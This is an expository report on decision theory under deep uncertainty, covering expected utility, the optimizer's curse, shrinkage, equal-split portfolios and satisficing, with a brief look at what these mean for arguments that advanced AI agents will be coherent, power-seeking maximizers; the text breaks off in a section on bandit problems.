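# Robust Satisficing versus Maximizing for Capable Agents in Unpredictable Worlds

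## Background: expected utility, and worlds an agent cannot model

Decision theory studies choice by agents that are uncertain what their choices will bring about. An agent is anything that selects among options, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. The field's standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which means picking the option with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. To follow this rule, an agent needs a list of what might happen and a probability for each item. Critics in economics, engineering and philosophy have long objected that in many important decisions the agent has only a poor guess at either. They argue that it would then do better to choose an option that turns out acceptably in a wide range of cases than the one that looks best on that guess.

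The advice can be extended into a prediction that capable agents will come to follow it, because those that do not will either learn to or lose out to those that do. This prediction matters for the study of advanced artificial intelligence, where two influential arguments describe capable agents as maximizers.

### Expected utility

A decision problem has three ingredients, as Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets it out. There are options, which the agent chooses among; states of the world, which determine what each option leads to; and outcomes. For someone deciding between the train and the car, the states include how well the trains are running and how heavy the traffic is, and the outcomes include arriving on time and arriving late. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply its utility in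 each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An expected utility maximizer picks the option for which this sum is highest.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where the utility numbers come from. Someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. This person is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

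The rule's standing rests on two theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles with known probabilities meet a few consistency conditions, then utilities can be assigned so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that an agent that prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy seven postulates acts as though it maximized expected utility, using a utility function and a single set of probabilities of its own, even when no one else can supply the probabilities.

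"As though" means that the agent need not calculate anything; utility, as Stefánsson points out, is only a way of describing its preferences in numbers. Savage's postulates also do not require the agent's probabilities to be accurate, so a perfectly consistent agent can be badly wrong. The economist Ken Binmore stresses this gap in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017).

The table below is a running example. An agent has three options and considers four states possible. The top row shows its best guess at each state's probability, and the other entries are utilities.

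| Option | State 1 (0.6) | State 2 (0.2) | State 3 (0.1) | State 4 (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 70.5 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 56.5 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The sum for A is 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 70.5, so a maximizer takes A. If the guess is right, B yields 14 units less than A on average, and C yields 10.5 less. But A is the best option only in State 1. In each of the other three states B yields more than A, and A yields nothing in State 4. Rules that guard against a wrong guess, or that require only a good enough payoff, will select B or C.

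### Four ways of not knowing

How much an agent should trust the last column depends on how good its probabilities are and whether the four states are the right ones.

Under *risk*, the agent knows the probabilities. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on number 5 wins with probability 1/37. Stefánsson also counts as risk cases where an agent can reasonably act as if it knew the probabilities. For example, a patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients can treat 99% as the chance of success. The case for A is strongest if the agent in the table has this sort of evidence for its probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

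Under *ambiguity*, several probability distributions fit the evidence equally well. For example, the result of a football match may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off. The player has had a red card in 10% of past games, but someone betting on the match does not know the player's mood today, and a probability of 5% or 20% would fit the record about as well. A classic laboratory version, which Binmore describes, uses an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. An agent in this position would need several rows of probabilities at the head of its table and would have no grounds for picking one of them.

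An agent has a *misspecified model* when the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose a cook suspects that the kitchen scale is off and assumes that it adds the same number of grams to everything, when in fact it reads 5% too high. More weighings will sharpen the cook's estimate of the fixed error, but no such estimate can be right, because the true error grows with the weight. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent 2001) distinguishes misspecifications that are hard to detect with the amount of data economists usually have from those that no amount of data would reveal.

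*Unawareness* is worse in one respect, because the agent has left out a possible state, outcome or option. A family planning a picnic might consider rain and traffic but not that the park could be closed for a film shoot. Stefánsson gives the more serious example of using solar geoengineering against climate change, where there are plausibly important states and outcomes that nobody has yet considered. In the table, an unconsidered state would be a missing fifth column. An agent unaware of a possible state also has a misspecified model, but an agent can have a misspecified model without being unaware of any state. The cook with the scale, for example, may have thought of every weight the flour could have.

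*Deep uncertainty* is a common umbrella term, used here for any situation in which the agent cannot justify a single set of probabilities, or a single model, for what may happen. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) reports that researchers in operations research and engineering use the term both when one can list plausible alternatives but not rank them by likelihood and when "what is known is only that we do not know." An agent can also have a misspecified model and not doubt it. Such an agent believes it faces ordinary risk and will have no reason to be cautious until something goes wrong.

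### Knight's distinction and Savage's small worlds

The idea that some uncertainty cannot be measured goes back at least to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits when competition ought to eliminate them, and he argued that the puzzle came from using the word "risk" for two different kinds of situation. In the first, one knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from statistics. An insurer can pool such cases until hardly any doubt remains, and Knight held that such measurable uncertainty is in effect not uncertainty at all. In the second, the situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with others. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for this kind, and thought that most decisions in life and business involve it. His category is broader than ambiguity because,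 as Binmore observes, it can include an agent whose beliefs are too disorderly to form even a set of candidate distributions.

Knight also conceded a point that defenders of expected utility could build on. He wrote that in a single case, the difference between risk and uncertainty does not affect conduct, because a person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and treats it as any other probability. Savage's theorem gave that habit a foundation. According to Hansen and Sargent, Savage undermined Knight's distinction because anyone who obeys the axioms has a definite personal probability for everything. An agent facing the unknown can therefore always assign probabilities, and the open question is how well it will do if it maximizes expected utility with them.

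Savage was more guarded about this than many of his followers. He treated a whole plan as a single decision, in which the agent settles now what it will do in each situation it may meet. This report calls such a plan a *policy*. He summed up the approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", in contrast to the proverb about crossing bridges when you come to them. Savage wrote that following the first proverb to its logical end would mean surveying every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in light of every unknown state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because no one could come close to doing it. People cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. Instead, they construct a *small world*, a model simple enough that they can look before they leap inside it. Savage could give no rule for choosing small worlds and suspected that none exists.

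Savage's first example is a very small world. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. The two states are that the sixth egg is good or that it is rotten. The three acts are to break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Using the saucer protects the other five eggs but means a little more washing-up.

Most decisions leave out more than this, and Savage showed how the omission can distort the probabilities inferred from a person's choices. He imagined Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday in a warm place. Suppose the holiday has a probability of 1/2 and the car is worth twice as much to him if it happens. Jones will then value a bet that pays a convertible if the holiday happens at twice the value of a bet that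 pays one if it doesn't. Anyone who assumes the car has a fixed value will infer that he gives the holiday a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the fuller world around it. He thought the danger of being misled in practice was remote, but he admitted that he could find no workable test for it and called that "ground for caution".

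Binmore has built a larger case on these passages. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, Binmore (2007) defines a large world as one where it is not always feasible to look before you leap. The large worlds he mainly has in mind in *Rational Decisions* are science and macroeconomics. He tends to quote Savage as calling any use of the theory outside a small world "utterly ridiculous", which is somewhat stronger than the text. Savage used the phrase about planning a whole life in one go, and went on to defend looking before leaping as the right principle to study.

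Binmore's argument does not depend on the quotation. On his reading, Savage's agent must do a great deal of work before it has any probabilities to use in maximizing. It considers each piece of information it might receive, asks what it would then believe, and revises its answers until they are consistent, which yields a single set of probabilities. In a large world the agent cannot finish this process, and sooner or later it meets an event it never considered. It then has reason to redraw its list of states, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, provides no method for doing so. Binmore keeps the theory as a modelling tool and gives up only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide everything.

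Shafer (1986) goes further and criticizes the theory even for small worlds. *Savage Revisited* argues that Savage's case for his postulates relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Savage's son, Sam Savage (2020), grants in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* that it is naive to model a large world as if it were a small one, but denies that small models are therefore useless. He says that someone who wants to build an airliner should start from a paper airplane, which flies, rather than a good-looking model made of plastic blocks, which does not. That seems right, but while it supports consulting an expected utility calculation in a large world, it does not show that an agent should do whatever the calculation recommends.

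### The argument in five premises

The claim that capable agents will not be maximizers combines several steps, each of which can fail separately. Three terms need preliminary definitions. *Satisficing* is choosing an option that meets a set threshold, whether or not it is the best. A *robust* option performs acceptably, by some stated measure, across a wide range of possible states or models. *Hedging* is accepting a lower average result to reduce variation between outcomes.

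1. Capable agents face worlds that they cannot model well.
2. In such worlds, robust, hedged or satisficing policies do better than maximizing expected utility on a best guess.
3. Learning, selection or reflection moves capable agents toward whatever does better.
4. So capable agents converge on such policies.
5. Arguments that advanced agents will be coherent maximizers and will seek power assume otherwise, so those arguments weaken.

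Savage's remarks support premise 1 for human beings but do not settle it for agents in general, since an agent with more computing power can treat larger worlds as small. Binmore gives a reason to think that more computing power would raise this limit but not remove it. Nobody would blame Isaac Newton, he notes, for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add. An agent could not have foreseen some surprises just by thinking harder with the concepts it had.

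Premise 2 is close to what many analysts of deep uncertainty recommend. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso, who propose "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome" instead of maximizing utility. Engineers had practical reasons to move in a similar direction. According to Hansen and Sargent, control theorists found from the mid-1970s that policies designed on the assumption of a correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should have. But the premise lists three different kinds of policy, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, option B in the table has the least variation, but it is no use to an agent that requires at least 80.

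Premise 3 turns advice into prediction, but Knight's distinction casts doubt on it. An agent learns from a series of similar cases which decision rule does better. If its situation is too nearly unique to provide probabilities, it may also be too nearly unique to show which rule works. Knight's view offers a partial answer, because he thought that even unique decisions show some regularity when grouped by the person who makes them. Premise 4 also follows only if "better" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. A better policy could be one that rarely ends in disaster or one with a higher average score, and learning or selection may reward either.

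Premise 5 concerns two arguments about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent that does not act as an expected utility maximizer leaves itself open to guaranteed loss. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Premise 5 holds only if the policies in premise 4 are a real alternative to maximizing expected utility, and Savage's omelet example shows why this can't be assumed. Breaking the sixth egg into a saucer looks like hedging, but a maximizer who thinks the egg may well be rotten will also do it.

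## How maximizing on a mistaken model goes wrong

Option A had the highest expected utility in the earlier table, 70.5, but that number is an estimate based on the agent's guess that State 1 has a probability of 0.6. When an agent compares options, some of its estimates will be too high and others too low. An option can rank first by being good or by being overrated, so the highest estimate is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is the simplest reason to believe premise 2, that maximizing on a best guess does badly in a world the agent cannot model well.

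### The optimizer's curse

The curse does not depend on careless or slanted estimates. Suppose an agent's estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average if the agent could repeat it many times. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Write v for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The last term averages zero because the estimate of m is unbiased. So the agent's surprise, μₖ − vₖ, cannot be positive on average, and its average is negative whenever the agent might choose wrongly.

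Suppose an agent chooses among ten options whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The errors in its estimates have the same distribution. The estimates vary with both the true values and the errors, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages about 2.18. On average, half of that is error, so an agent that picks the option with the top estimate gets about 1.09 when it expected 2.18.

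The agent has still chosen well. An option picked at random would average 0, and an agent that knew all ten true values would average only 1.54. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate and that the decision itself need not be bad. The size of the curse also depends on how different the options really are. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures from 2007, an agent chooses among three options, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are equally good, it overestimates its choice by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 3 apart, the average overestimate is 0.07 and the agent finds the best option 98% of the time.

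The optimism does harm when the agent compares its favorite option with one whose value it knows more accurately. Suppose the agent with ten options can also take a guaranteed payoff of 1.5. It will refuse this about four times in five, because its highest estimate is usually above 1.5, and the option it chooses instead will be worth about 1.2 on average.

Computer programs that use Q-learning have the same problem. They learn by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. A program updates its estimate for one action using the highest of its estimates for the actions that could follow, which pushes the new estimate up. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes a remedy from the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt. The program keeps two sets of estimates, learned from different data, and uses one set to pick the best next action and the other to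 value it. Luck that inflated an action's value in one set is unlikely to have done so in the other.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at any particular option, the agent needs a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for how much options of this kind are worth. It then treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with the prior. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the result is a weighted average:

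revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of true values)²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate toward the prior mean, and pulls the noisiest estimates the most. In the example with ten options, α is 1/2, so the top estimate of 2.18 shrinks to 1.09, which is what the agent will get on average. Halving all ten estimates doesn't change their order, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it.

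When some estimates are less reliable than others, adjusting them toward the prior mean can change which option ranks first. Suppose an investor's prior for the value of new ventures has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. An untested technology has an estimated value of 10, with an error standard deviation of 5. A more familiar business has an estimated value of 7, with an error standard deviation of 1. Combining each estimate with the prior cuts the first by half, to 5, and multiplies the second by 25/26, giving about 6.7. The investor should therefore choose the familiar business.

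The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated this kind of choice with 30 imaginary charities. The number of lives they saved per million dollars had a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities and 200 for the other half, the "speculative" ones. An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. A third evaluator did better still by multiplying the speculative estimates by 0.2 and the others by 0.8, then taking the highest result. This evaluator still maximized, but chose a speculative charity only when its original estimate was more than four times the highest estimate for the other half.

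*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this result holds generally. If the prior and the error model are correct, the revised estimate is the option's average true value given everything the agent has observed. Choosing the option with the highest revised estimate therefore does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses the same information, including choosing by the raw estimates.

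But this condition is hard to meet. If the agent with ten options wrongly believes that true values have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, it will keep 25/26 of each estimate, expect about 2.09 and still get 1.09. If the investor thinks the estimate for the untested technology is as reliable as the other one, that estimate shrinks only to 9.6, and the investor buys the wrong venture. In both cases the agent applies the remedy as prescribed and gets almost no benefit.

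Real evaluators have trouble getting these inputs right. As titotal points out, they see only estimates of charities' effects, not the true effects, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread comes from real differences. Evaluators may also make the same mistake about several charities at once, and the calculation is sensitive to the shape of the distributions at their extremes, where the top options lie. GiveWell, an organization that ranks charities, does not correct explicitly for the curse, but it does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programs by 0.13 because almost all the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. That factor is a judgment, and someone else could defend a rather different one.

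Companies that run online experiments have much better data, since they can test thousands of small changes to a website. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they still overestimate the changes they select. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for this overestimate. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly, while using one set of data to choose an option and another to estimate its value did best when the options were similar.

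### Optimized portfolios against an equal split

The best-known test of these ideas comes from investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets for the best trade-off between high average return and low variance. The calculation uses each asset's expected return, its variance, and its covariance with every other asset, which measures how much their returns move together. Investors estimate these from past returns.

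DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 such models with the rule of putting an equal share, 1/N, into each of N assets. For seven datasets of monthly returns, they recalculated each model's weights every month from a window of past months and recorded the return over the following month. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return), the certainty-equivalent return (the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio) and turnover (the amount of trading required).

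A 2006 draft of the paper, titled *1/N*, shows how large the errors were. On a dataset of US stock sectors, Markowitz's method would have achieved a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if the investor had known the average returns and covariances for the whole period in advance. With estimates from past data, it achieved 0.08, while the equal split achieved 0.19.

In the draft's example, two assets both have a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into it and bets 535% against the other. Because the assets move almost in step, most of the risk in this bet cancels out, so a small error in the estimated return produces an enormous bet.

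The draft also works out how much data would be enough. In the simplest case, the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns. The equal split then does better on average if

S*² − S₁/ₙ² < N / M

Here S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio, S₁/ₙ is that of the equal split, and M is the number of months of data. The left side measures the loss from treating all assets alike, and the right side measures the loss from estimating N returns from M months. With Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, roughly in line with the US stock market, the left side is 0.0081. An investor with 25 assets would then need 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,090 months. DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that when the covariances are unknown too, an investor needs around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, while investors typically use 60 or 120.

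Several of the 14 models already included shrinkage but did not do much better. One Bayesian model had a lower Sharpe ratio than the equal split on almost every dataset because it still gave too much weight to the estimated returns. Models that used only the covariances, not the estimated returns, and did not allow bets against assets were among the most successful.

Later researchers have defended optimization, mostly by working out when it should win. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) proves that if a single factor drives all returns and the remaining risks cancel out across assets, the equal split approaches the optimum as the number of assets grows, so optimizing gains almost nothing. The paper also finds that mixing the equal split with an optimized portfolio beats the equal split alone when the investor has few assets relative to the months of data.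 With many assets, an investor can beat the equal split by adding portfolios based on machine learning or on known pricing anomalies, but only while those remain profitable.

*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeats the original comparison with data up to 2023. More models beat the equal split than before, but none did so on every dataset and measure. Markowitz's unadjusted method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against the equal split's 0.19 on one dataset, and 0.06 against 0.22 on another. An investor who could predict which kind of dataset was coming would do well to optimize, but these results give little help in predicting it.

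More recent work looks for ways to keep the optimizer's errors small. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) treats estimation error as a reason to hold fewer assets, since each one adds quantities to estimate. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that shrinking toward equal weights helps most over short horizons, and that optimized weights become more competitive over longer ones, where patterns in the covariances persist. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) notes that an equal split can beat the estimated optimum while being far from the true one, so its record does not show that it is close to ideal.

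### Why a simple rule can predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the equal split a standard example in his defense of *heuristics*, simple rules that use only part of the available information. He is fond of a story about Markowitz, which Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, retells: when Markowitz invested for his own retirement, he used an equal split. Gigerenzer's explanation for the success of such rules is a standard result in statistics, which divides the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

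average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, averaging over all the samples of data it might have received. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method can fit many patterns, so it has low bias, but it also fits accidents in the data and has high variance. A simple rule makes much the same errors whichever sample it receives. It predicts better if its bias adds less error than the flexible method's variance does.

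A baker who sells many kinds of bread wants to predict demand for each, knowing that the average across all kinds is 100 loaves a day. The true averages for individual kinds differ from this with a standard deviation of 10, and daily sales of each kind fluctuate with a standard deviation of 30. A simple rule that predicts 100 for every kind has an average squared error of 10² = 100, not counting the daily fluctuations. A more detailed method that uses each kind's own average over the past n days has an error of 30²/n, or 900/n. With three days of records, the detailed method's error is 300, three times the simple rule's. The errors are equal at nine days, and after that the detailed method is more accurate.

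So simple rules do worse than optimizing when data are plentiful, when there are few quantities to estimate, or when the options differ so much that treating them alike works badly. DeMiguel and colleagues find nearly the same conditions for portfolios. Their inequality makes the same comparison as the baker's, with the equal split's bias on the left and the optimizer's variance on the right.

After nine days, α is 1/2, and the baker can do better than either method by predicting halfway between 100 and the kind's own average. This prediction has an average squared error of 50, compared with 100 for each of the other two methods. The simple rule is an extreme case of shrinkage, with α set to 0. With very little data, the right α is close to 0, so a Bayesian would choose a value near that.

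### Maximizing with the errors counted in

The failures described so far all come from calculating a best guess and then maximizing as if it were true. Expected utility theory does not require this. Savage's agent chooses among whole policies, and "split the money equally" is one such policy. DeMiguel and colleagues scored their portfolios by certainty-equivalent return, which measures expected utility for an investor who cares about mean and variance. If the equal split scores highest given how little the investor can learn from 120 months of data, a maximizer who accounts for that limit will choose it.

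This reply is right but incomplete, because the agent now needs a sound model of its own errors, and the Bayesian investors in the portfolio tests had models of their errors that were not good enough. Their mistakes were also fairly mild. When DeMiguel and colleagues simulated returns that fitted the optimizer's assumptions exactly, the equal split still did better with 25 or 50 assets, even when the optimizer had 500 years of data. Much of the trouble was therefore variance, which enough data would eventually remove. An agent with a misspecified model may keep earning less than a safe option would have paid, however much data it learns from. The case for a different decision rule is strongest under deep uncertainty, where an agent cannot justify any one value of α.

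## Satisficing: choosing an option that is good enough

An agent that cannot justify any one set of probabilities could stop looking for the best option and settle for one that is good enough. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, formalized this idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He complained that the standard theory requires an agent to foresee every outcome, rank them all and attach probabilities to them. He saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complicated, and wanted a theory for creatures with limited information and limited ability to calculate. In a 1956 article, he named the alternative *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". According to *Satisficing* (2022), by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, that article showed that even an organism with very simple mental abilities can survive this way.

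### Simon's search rule

Simon's main simplification was to replace the whole scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level. The agent considers its options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, without checking whether a later one would be better.

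Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking eight moves ahead for each player. The rules allow about 10²⁴ sequences of that length, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a good move instead of the best one.

The threshold also changes with experience, rising when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falling when it has trouble finding any, so an agent that starts out too ambitious will eventually accept something. An agent can also keep its threshold and search for more options, and Simon defined an organism's persistence by how much it does this. If the agent has several goals that it cannot weigh against each other, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job, it can set a threshold for each.

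Simon's 1953 draft of the article lists three ways to apply a threshold when an option's outcome is uncertain, and they can give different answers. Take a threshold of 50 and options A, B and C from the earlier table.

- If every possible outcome must reach 50, no option qualifies, since even B yields only 45 in State 4. The agent has to lower its threshold or find a fourth option.
- If only the expected utility must reach 50, all three qualify, and the agent takes whichever it considers first.
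- If the probability of getting less than 50 must be no more than 0.2, A and B qualify but C does not.

Only the first test works without probabilities.

### A procedure, a standard and a description

People use the word "satisficing" for three different things. It can be a search procedure, in which an agent examines options in turn and stops at the first that meets a threshold. It can be a standard of rational choice that permits an agent to take any option that meets the threshold, even if it knows of a better one. Or it can be a description of how people and organizations behave.

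Good evidence supports this description. In an experiment reported by Artinger and colleagues, participants had to work out the value of each option from a string of positive and negative numbers and indicate which one they preferred at each moment. They moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they found one above a certain value. Used-car dealers start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells, so two nearly identical cars on the same lot can have different prices. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, found that hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players fit a satisficing model and conflict with models of maximization.

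This is evidence about what people do. It doesn't show whether they would do better with another method, or whether they value reaching the threshold for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### When a threshold rule maximizes

Someone selling a piano receives offers one at a time. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. Each one also costs the seller $20 in advertising, and a buyer the seller refuses does not come back. The seller knows all this and wants to make as much money as possible on average.

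The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least r, where r is the price at which one more offer would bring an expected gain of exactly $20. The chance that the next offer beats r is (1000 − r)/1000, and an offer that beats it does so by (1000 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives

(1000 − r)² / 2000 = 20, so r = 800

With this threshold, the seller waits for five offers on average, pays $100 for them and sells for an average of $900, which leaves $800. Taking the first offer would leave $480. Holding out for $980 would take 50 offers on average, and the advertising would cost more than the piano brought in.

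In the appendix to his 1955 article, Simon worked out a similar case in which the seller has a deadline. The best threshold on any day is the price the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well afterwards. Suppose the piano seller pays nothing for advertising but will see only three buyers. The seller should accept any offer from the third buyer. That offer will average $500, so the seller should accept the second buyer's offer only if it is at least $500. This plan yields an average of $625 from the last two buyers, so the seller should accept the first offer only if it is at least $625.

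Both sellers take the first offer that meets a threshold, and the one with a deadline lowers the threshold as time passes, as Simon's satisficer does. Yet both are maximizing expected value, so the fact that an agent stops at a good enough option does not show that it wants nothing better.

### When the distribution is unknown

To calculate the $800 threshold, the piano seller would need to know how offers are distributed. Simon made the same point about his house seller, who would need "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers. He suggested that a seller without this information will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

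A threshold rule can sometimes work with less information. In the *secretary problem*, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can only rank them against each other, and cannot go back to one already passed over. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject the first 37% and then hire the first who is better than all of them. The employer learns the threshold from experience, but still has to know how many candidates there are and that their order is random.

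Suppose instead that the piano seller is wrong about the distribution of offers, and no buyer will offer more than $700. A maximizer who never doubts the original distribution will hold out for $800 forever and keep paying for advertising. A satisficer who also starts at $800, but lowers the threshold by $100 after every five refusals, will clear about $317 on average. A seller who knew the true range would clear about $533. A maximizer who had treated the top of the range as uncertain would also have lowered the price. The satisficer's advantage is that it can recover from a mistake it didn't anticipate.

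Errors in the other direction are harder to correct. If offers in fact range up to $3,000, both the maximizer and the satisficer will accept the first one above $800 and end up about $780 worse off than an informed seller. A satisficer that sells many pianos can learn to raise its threshold, but one that sells a single piano never finds out that its threshold was too low.

Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing is usually inferior to optimizing under risk but can do better when the agent cannot foresee all the states and consequences. Some of their evidence is less direct than it looks. For example, a simple rule that predicts a customer will buy again only if their last purchase was recent enough beat far more complicated statistical methods across 60 datasets. The rule contains a threshold, but it probably succeeded because, like the baker's method, it is simple and has low variance.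 The comparison tested how well each method predicts, not whether an agent should accept less than the best. The equal split between assets is not evidence for satisficing either because, as the survey notes, it involves no threshold or search.

### Refusing a free improvement

It is hard to see why an agent would choose a worse option when it knows of a better one and could take it just as easily. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of essays by moral philosophers, Byron gives the example of someone who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and currently prefers the Zinfandel. The Shiraz is satisfactory, but that doesn't seem to be a reason to open it.

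In a 1985 lecture, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Slote argues that a rational person may seek less than the best and sometimes even reject what is better. In one of his examples, which Thomas Hurka discusses in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), you have had a good lunch and are not hungry, but you would enjoy a free snack nearby. It seems absurd to call you irrational for not getting it.

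In a review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Couto distinguishes two cases. Someone who declines chocolates because of their weight or their work is accepting less pleasure to get more of something else, which a maximizer would also do. The disputed case is a person who would enjoy the chocolates, expects no downside, and declines because they have had enough.

Slote compares rationality to morality, which may require you to call an ambulance for a stranger but not to risk your life. Perhaps rationality also sets a minimum that people are free to exceed. James Dreier, in Byron's collection, replies that ethics involves two points of view, that of duty and that of the saint, while rationality only involves responding to the reasons one has. If all the drinker's reasons together favor the Zinfandel, the drinker has no second point of view from which to choose the Shiraz. Dreier seems right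 about this case. Slote would need to explain what sets the minimum and why a known improvement with no downside does not count once that minimum is met.

Slote also connects satisficing with the virtue of moderation. But David Schmidtz points out that a threshold can be immoderate, since someone might regard three dozen cookies as a satisfactory serving. Couto imagines a person who prizes knowledge of geography and can take a pill containing either 12 units of it or 6. Choosing the 6-unit pill would not be virtuous. The snack example is probably persuasive because pleasure matters less to people who are already content, and a maximizer can represent that with a utility function that levels off.

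Some defenders of maximizing go further and argue that satisficing is really always maximizing, because whatever makes an option good enough can go into the agent's utility function. This works when the agent has a real drawback in mind, such as the time it takes to shop for a car. But if they adjusted the utility function after the fact to fit any possible choice, every agent would count as a maximizer, and we could not use the claim that capable agents will be maximizers to predict what they will do.

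Satisficing is easier to defend when the agent cannot identify a best option. Tucker reports a consensus among philosophers that an agent unaware of some of its options may take the best one it knows of if that is good enough. Two options, such as careers, may also be so different that neither is better. Couto argues that a satisficing principle is then unnecessary, because maximizing is impossible and both options are satisfactory. This conclusion seems premature, since an agent with many such options still needs a way to reject poor ones and stop looking.

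So the objection succeeds against satisficing as a standard for agents that can see and compare their options, but not as a procedure for agents that cannot. Even as a standard, satisficing only permits the worse option, so an agent may do anything that meets its threshold, including turning itself into a maximizer.

### Satisficing bandits

*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) defines satisficing precisely for an agent that learns as it acts. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or "arms". Each arm i gives random rewards with a fixed average mᵢ that the agent does not know. The agent must divide its plays between trying arms to learn about them and using the one that looks best.

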